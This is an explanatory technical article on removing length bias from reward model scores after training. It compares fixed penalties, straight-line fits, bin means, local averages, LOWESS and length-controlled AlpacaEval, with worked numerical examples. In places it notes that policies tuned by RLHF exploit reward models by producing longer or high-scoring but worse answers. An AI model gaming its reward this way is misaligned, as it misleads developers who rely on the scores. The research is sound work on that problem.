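# Removing length bias from reward model scores by regression after training

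## Reward models, length bias and correction after training

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number used in place of a human judgment of how good the answer is. Developers use reward models because a single run to tune a language model can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people can grade. The procedure of collecting human preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and tuning a language model for high scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

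Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and a language model tuned on such scores tends to become wordy. Some remedies rebuild the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that corrects the scores afterwards, without changing the model. The method fits the trend of score against length on a batch of scored answers, subtracts that trend from each score, and uses the remainder as the corrected score. The paper tests this on reward models from 2024.

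### Training on pairs

Training starts from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The link from these marks to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $q$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and with $r$ for the score, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

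When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that annotators prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the average of $-\log \sigma(r(q,y_w) - r(q,y_l))$ as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotators chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model is usually an ordinary language model with one extra linear layer, which turns its last internal representation into a score.

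The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. This means that comparisons determine the true reward only up to an arbitrary shift for each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this fact. If an answer about tax law scores 4 and a poem scores 2, the scores don't show that the tax answer is better. This matters for the correction because it usually pools answers from many prompts, while nearly every use of the scores compares answers to one prompt.

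### What the scores are for

One use is grading whole language models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to judge 184 language models this way. For each instruction, they converted the score difference between the two answers into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then averaged the probabilities over all instructions to get a win rate.

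Best-of-n selection is simpler. It samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change.

Online reinforcement learning does change the weights. The language model (here called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, over and over. Pushed hard enough, this loop finds answers that score well and read badly. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

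$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/\beta},$$

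where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. A shift of all scores on a prompt disappears into $Z(q)$, just as it disappeared from the Bradley-Terry formula. The size of the gaps between answers does not disappear. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7; with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 22,000. Best-of-n depends only on which answer comes first, but here a modest bonus for length can matter a great deal.

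Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train the language model straight on preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss, the kind of loss an ordinary classifier uses. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces, begins by solving the closed form above for the reward:

$$r(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q).$$

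Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the $Z(q)$ terms cancel, since both answers share a prompt. What is left is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right).$$

DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, but it needs preference pairs, and reward models are an inexpensive way to produce them. Huang and colleagues scored five sampled answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected. If the scores are biased towards length, the preferred answers will tend to be longer than the rejected ones.

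### Length bias and its size

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score longer answers higher whatever their actual helpfulness. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with the question why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is short and correct. The other is long, neatly formatted and wrong: it invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a reward model of 2024, gave the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula that gap amounts to a 50.4% preference, barely more than a coin toss, but best-of-n selection would keep the wrong answer all the same. (The wrong answer also has bold text and more paragraphs, so length may not deserve all the blame.)

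Length bias probably comes from the training data. Annotators are told to choose the more informative answer (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*), and informative answers are usually longer. A reward model can therefore fit many of the labels by favoring longer answers.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and found that score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. On one of these datasets, WebGPT (long-form question answering with human labels), tuning with PPO increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in score remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the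 untuned model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy tuned on the real reward model. The judges were language models and may have been biased toward longer answers. Such a bias cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time.

Those were small reward models from 2023, all built from Llama-7B. Huang and colleagues examined a broader set of 33 reward models from the August 2024 leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. For each model, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between score and answer length in characters. The mean absolute value was 0.293, but the correlations varied widely. Some were negative, which the absolute value doesn't show, meaning that those models tended to give shorter answers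 higher scores.

Newer reward models still show the correlation between score and length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured it on RewardBench 2, the successor benchmark, for four recent models near the top of its leaderboard and an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023. To help interpret the correlation, they also calculated it separately within sets of 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, then averaged over prompts. In another check, they held correctness fixed while varying length. For each of a set of grade-school maths questions, they had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often the reward model scored each correct answer above the wrong one.

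| Reward model | Correlation across all answers, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | +0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | +0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | +0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
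| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | +0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model shows the textbook form of length bias. It fails to separate correct from incorrect answers when they are of similar length, but appears accurate when the correct answer is the long one. The four newer models do worse when the correct answer is long, even though their scores also rise with length across the benchmark. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the oddest case. Its scores have a correlation of 0.369 with length across all answers but a slightly negative one within a prompt, and its accuracy drops by 25 percentage points when the correct answer is wordy. A human grader might also mark down a padded answer, but probably wouldn't rank it below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data meant to remove these models' preference for length.

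The correlation alone does not prove bias, for at least two reasons. The first is that a reward model's scores can shift freely from prompt to prompt. If they happen to be higher on prompts that call for long answers, score and length will correlate across the whole set, but this does not affect the choice between answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the mean absolute correlation for the same five reward models was 0.316 across all answers but about 0.10 within a prompt. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, shows a milder version of this pattern. Across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, score and length correlated at 0.31, yet the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

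The other reason is that longer answers can be better, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. They rebalanced the training pairs so that the longer answer was no longer usually preferred. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out human preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. This could mean that the reward model lost a real sign of quality, or that the held-out labels had the same bias as the training labels and the lost accuracy was never worth having.

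Splitting labelled pairs by which answer is longer tests for length bias more directly than a correlation does. On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For GRM-gemma2-2B, another reward model from 2024, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%.

### Ways to remove it

Most remedies act before or during reward model training. Developers can balance the preference data by length, as above, or give the reward model a separate output for length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put two linear heads on one network and trained their sum on the preference pairs, while pushing one head to correlate with length and the other not to. They discarded the length head before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues replace the correlation in such schemes with mutual information, which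 also captures nonlinear dependence. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the features of an answer that do not depend on length and train the reward model on those alone. All of these methods require a new training run. A fixed length penalty avoids retraining by subtracting a chosen constant times the length from every score, $r(q,y) - \alpha\,|y|$.

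The penalty is difficult to apply because $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work, so a thousand extra characters lowered the score by one point. But reward models score on different scales. Fein and colleagues report that the average gap between the better and the worse answers on RewardBench 2 is 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A one-point penalty is therefore about a tenth of the average gap for the first model and over a third for the second. The right value can also change during online training, because the relation between score and length shifts as the policy's answers change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving the constant to be tuned by hand.

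Huang and colleagues correct scores after training, using only a set of scored answers and their lengths. They treat each score as the sum of a calibrated part and a part that depends only on length, estimate the second part with a smooth curve (LOWESS, a form of locally weighted regression), and subtract it. The method needs no new preference labels or retraining. It also doesn't need the reward model's weights, unlike the methods of Fein and colleagues and of Shinoda and colleagues, which edit the model's internal activations as it scores. Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred scored answers are enough for a useful fit, and that correcting 300,000 took 30 seconds on a single CPU. The method does rely on an assumption about quality, because a curve fitted to scores and lengths cannot by itself separate a bonus for length from higher scores that longer answers deserved.

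## How the length trend is estimated and subtracted

In the notation of Huang and colleagues, with $r^*$ for the quality part of a score and $b$ for the length part,

$$r(q,y) = r^*(q,y) + b(|y|).$$

A developer can observe only the sum of the quality part and $b$. From these scores, the developer can estimate the length trend, which is the average score at each answer length in the calibration set (the batch of scored answers used for the fit). If quality doesn't vary with length in that set, the trend equals $b$ apart from a constant, and subtracting it leaves the quality part. Every method of estimating the trend relies on this independence assumption, and the methods differ only in how they fit the curve.

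Write $\hat m(\ell)$ for the estimated trend at length $\ell$. The calibrated score is

$$r_{\text{cal}}(q,y) = r(q,y) - \gamma\,\hat m(|y|).$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ is the calibration strength. Setting it to 0 leaves the score unchanged, and setting it to 1 subtracts the whole trend. Huang and colleagues added $\gamma$ for users who have reason to think that quality varies with length in their data and want to subtract more or less than the whole trend. Moving the entire curve up or down doesn't affect a comparison between two answers, because both scores change by the same amount.

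### A worked example

Suppose answers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 characters have mean scores of 0.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2. Answer A has 1,900 characters and scores 1.5. Answer B has 600 characters and scores 0.9, so A leads by 0.6.

Drawing straight segments between the four means gives a trend of 1.18 at A's length and 0.32 at B's. With $\gamma = 1$, A's calibrated score is 1.5 − 1.18 = 0.32 and B's is 0.9 − 0.32 = 0.58, so B now leads by 0.26. In general, A's lead is $0.6 - 0.86\gamma$, which is 0.17 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and reaches zero at $\gamma \approx 0.70$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, correcting with $\gamma = 1$ lowers the predicted chance that people prefer A from 65% to 44%.

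A fixed length penalty of 0.001 per character takes 1.3 points off A's lead, because A is 1,300 characters longer, and leaves a margin of −0.7. That is much more than the extra length seems to have added to A's score. The penalty also subtracts 0.5 for every 500 characters, while in this example the first 500 added 0.6 and the last 500 added only 0.1. It therefore overcorrects most when both answers are long. For example, suppose C has 2,000 characters and a score of 1.4, and D has 1,500 characters and a score of 1.2. The interpolated trend takes 0.1 off C's lead of 0.2 and C stays ahead, but the penalty takes off 0.5 and puts D ahead.

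### A straight line

The least flexible estimator is a straight line, $\hat m(\ell) = a + k\ell$, fitted to the scores by least squares. Subtracting it amounts to applying a constant penalty $k$ per unit of length. Because $k$ is estimated from the data, the penalty at least adjusts to the scale of each reward model's scores.

A line fitted to the four means above, with equal weight on each, has a slope of 0.00066 per character. For A and B it removes 0.86, almost exactly what the interpolated trend removes. For C and D it removes 0.33 and wrongly reverses the order. The line averages the steep and flat parts of the trend, so its slope is too shallow for short answers and too steep for long ones. The mean calibrated scores at the four lengths are −0.13, 0.14, 0.11 and −0.12. Their correlation with length is zero, but answers of medium length still score about a quarter of a point higher than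 both short and long ones.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, looked at which of eight sampled answers different reward models select. ODIN, which removes a linear correlation with length during training, mainly shifted selection towards medium-length answers and did not pick many more short ones. A linear correction of a curved trend would produce this pattern and may explain it, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

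A straight line works well even at lengths with few answers, because every answer in the calibration set affects the whole line. This also makes the fit sensitive to outliers, since one very long answer with a very low score can tilt the line and change the correction at all lengths. If the true trend is curved, the error is usually largest at the two ends of the range.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on a method for tuning language models, uses a refined version of the straight line to evaluate its trained models. The reference model (the model before tuning) first answers each prompt several times, which gives a mean and a standard deviation of the score and of the length in tokens for that prompt. The procedure then expresses each answer of the trained model relative to these values:

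$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mu_r(q)}{\sigma_r(q)}, \qquad \tilde \ell = \frac{\ell - \mu_\ell(q)}{\sigma_\ell(q)}.$$

Next it fits one line, $\tilde r \approx k\tilde\ell + b$, to all the trained model's answers in the evaluation set, subtracts the length part $k\tilde\ell$, and converts the result back to the original scale. In the original units an answer loses

$$k\,\sigma_r(q)\,\frac{\ell - \mu_\ell(q)}{\sigma_\ell(q)}.$$

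The penalty for an extra token therefore differs between prompts. An extra hundred tokens lowers the score less when the reference model's answers vary a lot in length than when they are all about equally long.

The paper says that the corrected reward has zero linear correlation with length, and concludes that improvements reflect quality rather than verbosity. Zero linear correlation doesn't guarantee this, because the reward can still favor medium-length answers, as in the example. The procedure also estimates $k$ separately for each trained model, so if a model's longer answers really are better, its $k$ is larger and the correction removes some of the reward those answers earned.

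### Bin means

A more flexible approach is to divide the length range into bins and subtract from each score the mean score of its bin. Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, traces the idea to a 1941 book by Ezekiel, who grouped the points of a scatterplot and plotted the group means. Zhao and colleagues average scores in bins of 25 tokens because the mean at each exact length is too noisy to read, but they use the bin means for plotting, not for correcting scores.

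Bin means assume that the trend is flat inside each bin and jumps at the edges. With bins of 500 characters centred on the four lengths of the example, the correction subtracts 1.2 from A's score and 0.2 from B's, so B's lead grows to 0.4. It would subtract 0.2 from the score of an answer with 749 characters but 0.8 from one with 751. Narrower bins make the jumps smaller but leave fewer answers in each bin. If scores at a given length have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of four answers has a standard error of 0.5, as large as most of the differences the correction is supposed to measure. An answer alone in its bin gets a calibrated score of exactly zero, however good it is. This happens mostly at the ends of the length range, where answers are rare. An outlier does less harm than it would with a straight line, because it affects only its own bin.

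| Correction at full strength | Taken off A's lead of 0.6 over B | A's lead afterwards | Taken off C's lead of 0.2 over D | C's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, 0.001 per character | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Straight line | 0.86 | −0.26 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Bin means | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interpolated means | 0.86 | −0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A variant also divides by the standard deviation $s_b$ of the scores in the bin:

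$$r_{\text{cal}}(q,y) = \frac{r(q,y) - \bar r_b}{s_b}.$$

The calibrated score then measures how unusual an answer's score is among answers of similar length, and it can reverse the ranking that subtraction alone gives. After subtracting bin means, A, in the long bin, has 0.3 and B, in the short bin, has 0.7. If the standard deviation of scores is 0.3 in the long bin and 1.0 in the short bin, dividing by it gives A 1.0 and B 0.7, so A is ahead again.

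Dividing makes sense if the reward model spreads its scores more widely at some lengths for reasons unrelated to quality. If long answers get similar scores because they are similarly good, dividing exaggerates small differences among them. Dividing also changes the scale of the scores, so a $\beta$ chosen for the old scores no longer fits in reinforcement learning. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* avoids this mismatch by converting the scores back to the original scale at the end.

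### The local average

The simpler of Huang and colleagues' two estimators replaces fixed bins with a window centred on each answer. The trend at length $\ell$ is the average score of all answers whose lengths lie within a distance $d$ of it:

$$\hat m(\ell) = \operatorname{mean}\{\, r(q_j,y_j) : \big||y_j| - \ell\big| < d \,\}.$$

Because this method has no bin edges, it subtracts nearly equal amounts from the scores of two answers of nearly equal length. But $d$ must still be small enough that $b$ is roughly constant inside the window, yet large enough that the window contains many answers.

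Huang and colleagues chose by intuition to set $d$ to the average length difference between paired answers in the data. This average is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how fast the trend bends or how densely the answers cover the range of lengths. On the UltraFeedback prompts they used for preference tuning, about 80% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters. On AlpacaEval only about 40% do, because the answers come from different models. The same rule should therefore give a wider window there.

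If a window contains fewer than ten answers, the method leaves the pair uncorrected. This avoids erratic corrections based on very few scores, but answers of unusual length keep any bonus or penalty their length gave them.

At the ends of the length range, the window becomes lopsided. Suppose the answers in the example are spread evenly between 500 and 2,000 characters and $d$ is 500. The shortest answers then have only longer neighbours, so their estimated trend is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the correction subtracts 0.3 too much from their scores. The longest answers have only shorter neighbours, so it subtracts 0.05 too little from theirs. Both errors favour long answers, so part of the length bias remains. An outlier counts as much as any other answer in the window.

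### LOWESS

LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing) fits a sloping line in each window instead of taking a flat average. Cleveland developed it at Bell Laboratories to draw a smooth curve through a scatterplot without first choosing a formula for it. For $n$ scored answers with scores $r_i$ and lengths $\ell_i$, the steps are as follows.

1. **Choose the neighbours.** For answer $i$, take the $q = \lceil fn \rceil$ answers closest to it in length. The bandwidth $f$ is the share of the calibration set used in each fit. Let $h_i$ be the distance in length to the farthest of these neighbours.

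2. **Weight them by distance.** Give neighbour $j$ the tricube weight
$$w_{ij} = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|\ell_i - \ell_j|}{h_i}\right)^3\right)^3.$$
An answer of the same length has weight 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way has 0.02.

3. **Fit a line.** Find the $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that minimize
$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,(r_j - \beta_0 - \beta_1 \ell_j)^2,$$
and take $\hat m(\ell_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ell_i$ as the trend at that length. Only this one point of the line matters. The next length gets a line of its own, and the points together trace the curve.

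4. **Mark down the outliers.** Compute the residuals $e_j = r_j - \hat m(\ell_j)$ and the median $s$ of their absolute values. Give each answer the robustness weight
$$\delta_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{e_j}{6s}\right)^2\right)^2 \text{ if } |e_j| < 6s, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

5. **Fit again.** Repeat step 3 with the weights $\delta_j w_{ij}$, then recompute the residuals and robustness weights. Cleveland found two rounds enough for almost all data. Huang and colleagues use three.

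6. **Subtract.** The calibrated score is $r_i - \gamma\,\hat m(\ell_i)$.

Fitting sloping lines instead of local averages removes most of the error at the ends of the length range. When all the neighbours of a short answer are longer, their average score would be too high, but a line can follow the trend down to the answer's own length. Cleveland recommends lines over local averages for a similar reason, which is that people usually plot variables they expect to be related. The fitted value is still less certain at the ends than in the middle, because the data lie on only one side.

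Sparse lengths cause a different problem. Step 1 chooses neighbours by count rather than distance, so every fit has enough answers, but some may be far away in length. Suppose one answer has 10,000 characters and all the others have fewer than 3,000. In its own fit, that answer has full weight and its neighbours are all in a distant cluster, so the line can tilt to pass close to it with little increase in error elsewhere. The answer's residual is then close to zero, whatever its quality, and the robustness weights don't help because a small residual looks like a good fit.

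The robustness weights do help with ordinary outliers. Cleveland shows this with measurements of 30 rubber specimens, where one outlier shifts the plain curve a lot but hardly moves the robust one. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, $6s$ is about four standard deviations, so step 4 excludes almost none of the answers. The documentation for statsmodels, the Python library that Huang and colleagues used, says the extra rounds are most useful when the noise has very heavy tails.

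LOWESS uses one value of $s$ for all lengths, so if scores vary more among long answers than among short ones, it reduces the weight of more long answers. A small group of answers with extremely low scores, such as refusals, may also lose all its weight. The curve then describes most answers rather than the average over all of them.

Huang and colleagues also tried subtracting the fixed penalty first and running LOWESS on the result. Mathematically, this should make no difference. Subtracting $\alpha\ell$ from every score lowers the slope of every local line by $\alpha$, so the residuals, the robustness weights and the calibrated scores at $\gamma = 1$ stay the same. Yet over the same range of bandwidths, they report average RewardBench gains of 2.84 to 3.11 points for the combination and 2.68 to 2.96 for LOWESS alone. The code probably differs from the paper's description, perhaps by fitting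 the curve to one set of scores and subtracting it from another. Until the discrepancy is explained, the figures for LOWESS alone are safer to cite.

### Judges that compare pairs, and more than one feature

Some judges only compare pairs of answers. GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, for example, returns a probability $p$ that the first answer is better than the second. Huang and colleagues invert the Bradley-Terry formula to convert this probability into a score margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit the margin as a function of the difference in length between the answers.

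Unlike the others, this version assigns the same bias to a 500-character difference whether the answers are short or long. In the worked example, the bias from that difference is 0.6 for short answers and 0.1 for long ones. If the bias is a function $b$ of each answer's length, $b$ must be a straight line for the bias in the margin to depend only on the length difference.

LOWESS can also handle several features at once. Huang and colleagues fitted scores against both length and a count of markdown features (headers, lists and bold text). They standardized the two features so that neither dominated the Euclidean distance used to measure closeness. The average gain on RewardBench was 2.58 points, compared with 2.93 for length alone. They suggest that the two features overlap, and that weighting them equally in the distance may be wrong.

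### Bandwidth and other settings

Cleveland considers the bandwidth, $f$, the only choice in LOWESS that has to depend on the data. It should be as large as possible without flattening a real pattern. For local lines, he estimates that the curve is about as flexible as a model with $2(1 + 1/f)$ free parameters. A straight line has 2. A bandwidth of 0.9 gives about 4, one of 1/3 gives 8, and one of 0.1 gives 22.

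Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.9 on RewardBench because they expected few answers at some lengths. Each local fit uses 5,373 of the 5,970 scored answers, so the curve can bend only gently. They report a bandwidth of 1/3 on their two larger sets, which have about 151,000 scores for AlpacaEval and 300,000 for preference tuning. They did not tune the settings for individual reward models.

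Huang and colleagues describe a bandwidth of 1/3 as the default in statsmodels, but the library's documentation gives 2/3 and uses 1/3 only in its code examples. The development version of the documentation also gives 2/3, as does an older release of the function by Jordan-Squire, Vogel and Perktold, in *Source code for statsmodels.nonparametric.smoothers_lowess*. Their three robustness rounds do match the default. If Huang and colleagues left the bandwidth unset, their runs on the larger sets used 2/3, which gives a curve with about 5 effective parameters instead of 8. Setting the bandwidth explicitly would avoid this ambiguity in repeat studies. Lamparth and colleagues did so in their 2026 re-test on five reward models, with a bandwidth of 1/3, three rounds and $\gamma = 1$.

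The difference may not matter much. On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues varied the bandwidth from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average gain over the 33 reward models moved by less than 0.3 points. Wider bandwidths reduced both the largest improvements and the largest losses. But this test covers only about 6,000 answers from one benchmark. Cleveland advises more care when the fitted values enter a later calculation, as they do here, than when the curve is only a visual aid. For such cases he recommends cross-validation, which predicts each point from a curve fitted without it and keeps the bandwidth with the smallest squared errors. This would also reveal an isolated answer that determines its own fitted value.

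The size of the calibration set seems to matter little for LOWESS. Huang and colleagues drew random subsets of RewardBench, from 1% of the pairs (about 30) to 50% (about 1,490), and repeated each size with ten random seeds. LOWESS gave fairly steady improvements across these sizes, while the local average did better as the subsets grew. Their claim that a few hundred answers are enough rests on this test. However, they fitted the curve on the same subset that they then corrected, so the test didn't measure how well a curve fitted on a few hundred answers corrects other answers.

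Applying the curve to new answers also takes a little more work than applying a straight line, because LOWESS produces no formula. The user has to keep the calibration set or a table of fitted values, and the library can evaluate the curve at chosen lengths. Lengths outside the fitted range are another problem, especially in online training, where answers can grow longer than any in the calibration set.

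The fit is fast enough to be practical. The number of operations grows roughly as $fn^2$, which is about 30 billion per round for 300,000 answers and a bandwidth of 1/3. Cleveland notes that points with the same horizontal value share one fitted value. Lengths are whole numbers, so 300,000 answers might have only 5,000 distinct lengths, which would cut the work by a factor of 60. The library can also fit lines at spaced-out lengths and interpolate between them, with a suggested spacing of 1% of the range for sets above 5,000 points. Huang and colleagues report a time of 30 seconds on one CPU, which is plausible with shortcuts like these. In their 2025 conference slides, they give the looser figure of under a minute.

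Length can be measured in characters or tokens. Huang and colleagues count characters, which don't depend on any model's tokenizer. Zhao and colleagues and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* count tokens. The unit matters little for a curve fitted to the data, as long as it stays the same throughout. A fixed penalty has to change with the unit. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average answer had 638 characters or 148 tokens, about 4.3 characters per token, so a penalty of 0.001 per character corresponds to about 0.0043 per token.

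### The shape of the trend

How much the extra flexibility helps depends on how curved real trends are. Zhao and colleagues studied this as part of FiMi-RM, a method for training reward models that they published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained ordinary reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score using only the answer's length in tokens. The network turns the length into 32 numbers, the way language models encode word positions, and passes them through several layers to produce the predicted score.

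The fitted curve rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some cases falls slightly. At 4.3 characters per token, the bend comes at roughly 430 characters, which is a short paragraph. If other reward models behave similarly, most answers from a modern chat model lie on the flat part, and a penalty based on the steep part would lower their scores far too much.

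The network is trained to maximize the absolute correlation between predicted and actual scores, which doesn't change when the predictions are stretched or shifted. The best possible predictor under this objective has the same shape as the length trend, but its height is arbitrary. The curve shows where the trend bends but not how many points an extra 100 tokens is worth, so subtracting it from the scores would require a further regression to set its scale. FiMi-RM instead retrains the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the curve, alternating every eight steps between updating the curve and updating the reward model. This changes the model itself rather than correcting its scores after training. The evidence on shape comes from two base models and one collection of fairly short dialogues, so the bend at 100 tokens may not carry over to other reward models.

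Huang and colleagues' LOWESS method assumes a linear relation only within each window, though Zhao and colleagues group it with the linear methods. Together, the local lines can follow a curve if the bandwidth is small enough, but a rise that ends at 100 tokens could easily disappear when each fit uses 90% of the data. Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with an uncorrected reward model, a fixed length penalty and ODIN, but not with LOWESS. Their results support a curved correction over a linear one, but don't show whether a neural network fits the curve better than LOWESS does.

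### How much of the trend remains

Huang and colleagues measured the mean absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench. It fell from 0.293 to 0.209 with the fixed penalty, to 0.039 with the local average and to 0.023 with LOWESS. The penalty reduced it least, partly because it made some models prefer short answers. The other two methods were fitted to the same answers on which the correlation was measured, so their low figures are less impressive than they look.

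Lamparth and colleagues found a similar result on AlpacaEval with their five reward models: LOWESS reduced the mean absolute correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly.

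## Correcting relative to a reference answer or within a prompt

Fitting one length trend to all scored answers ignores which prompt each answer belongs to. Several methods instead use the differences between an answer and a reference answer to the same prompt, and some relate the difference in score to the difference in length.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the baseline and the judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. A model can raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

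They fitted a logistic regression with three terms. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $q$,

$$P(y_m \succ y_b \mid q) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s_m}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_q}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the judge's preferences depend on them. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. In the instruction term, $h_q$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ lets the effect of that difficulty vary by model.

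The adjusted figure, the length-controlled win rate, comes from the same equation with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_q\, \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_q\big).$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4 and $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and the model's answer to an instruction with $h_q = 0$ is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.61, so the regression predicts a 55% chance that the judge prefers the model's answer. Without the length term, it predicts 40%.

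Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulties $h_q$ in a joint regression over all models, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier results. With 128 models, the regression has 1,189 parameters, estimated from 103,040 comparisons.

All three terms change sign when the two models swap places, and all three are zero when the baseline is compared with itself. The adjusted figure therefore still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and the win rates of two models against each other add up to 100%.

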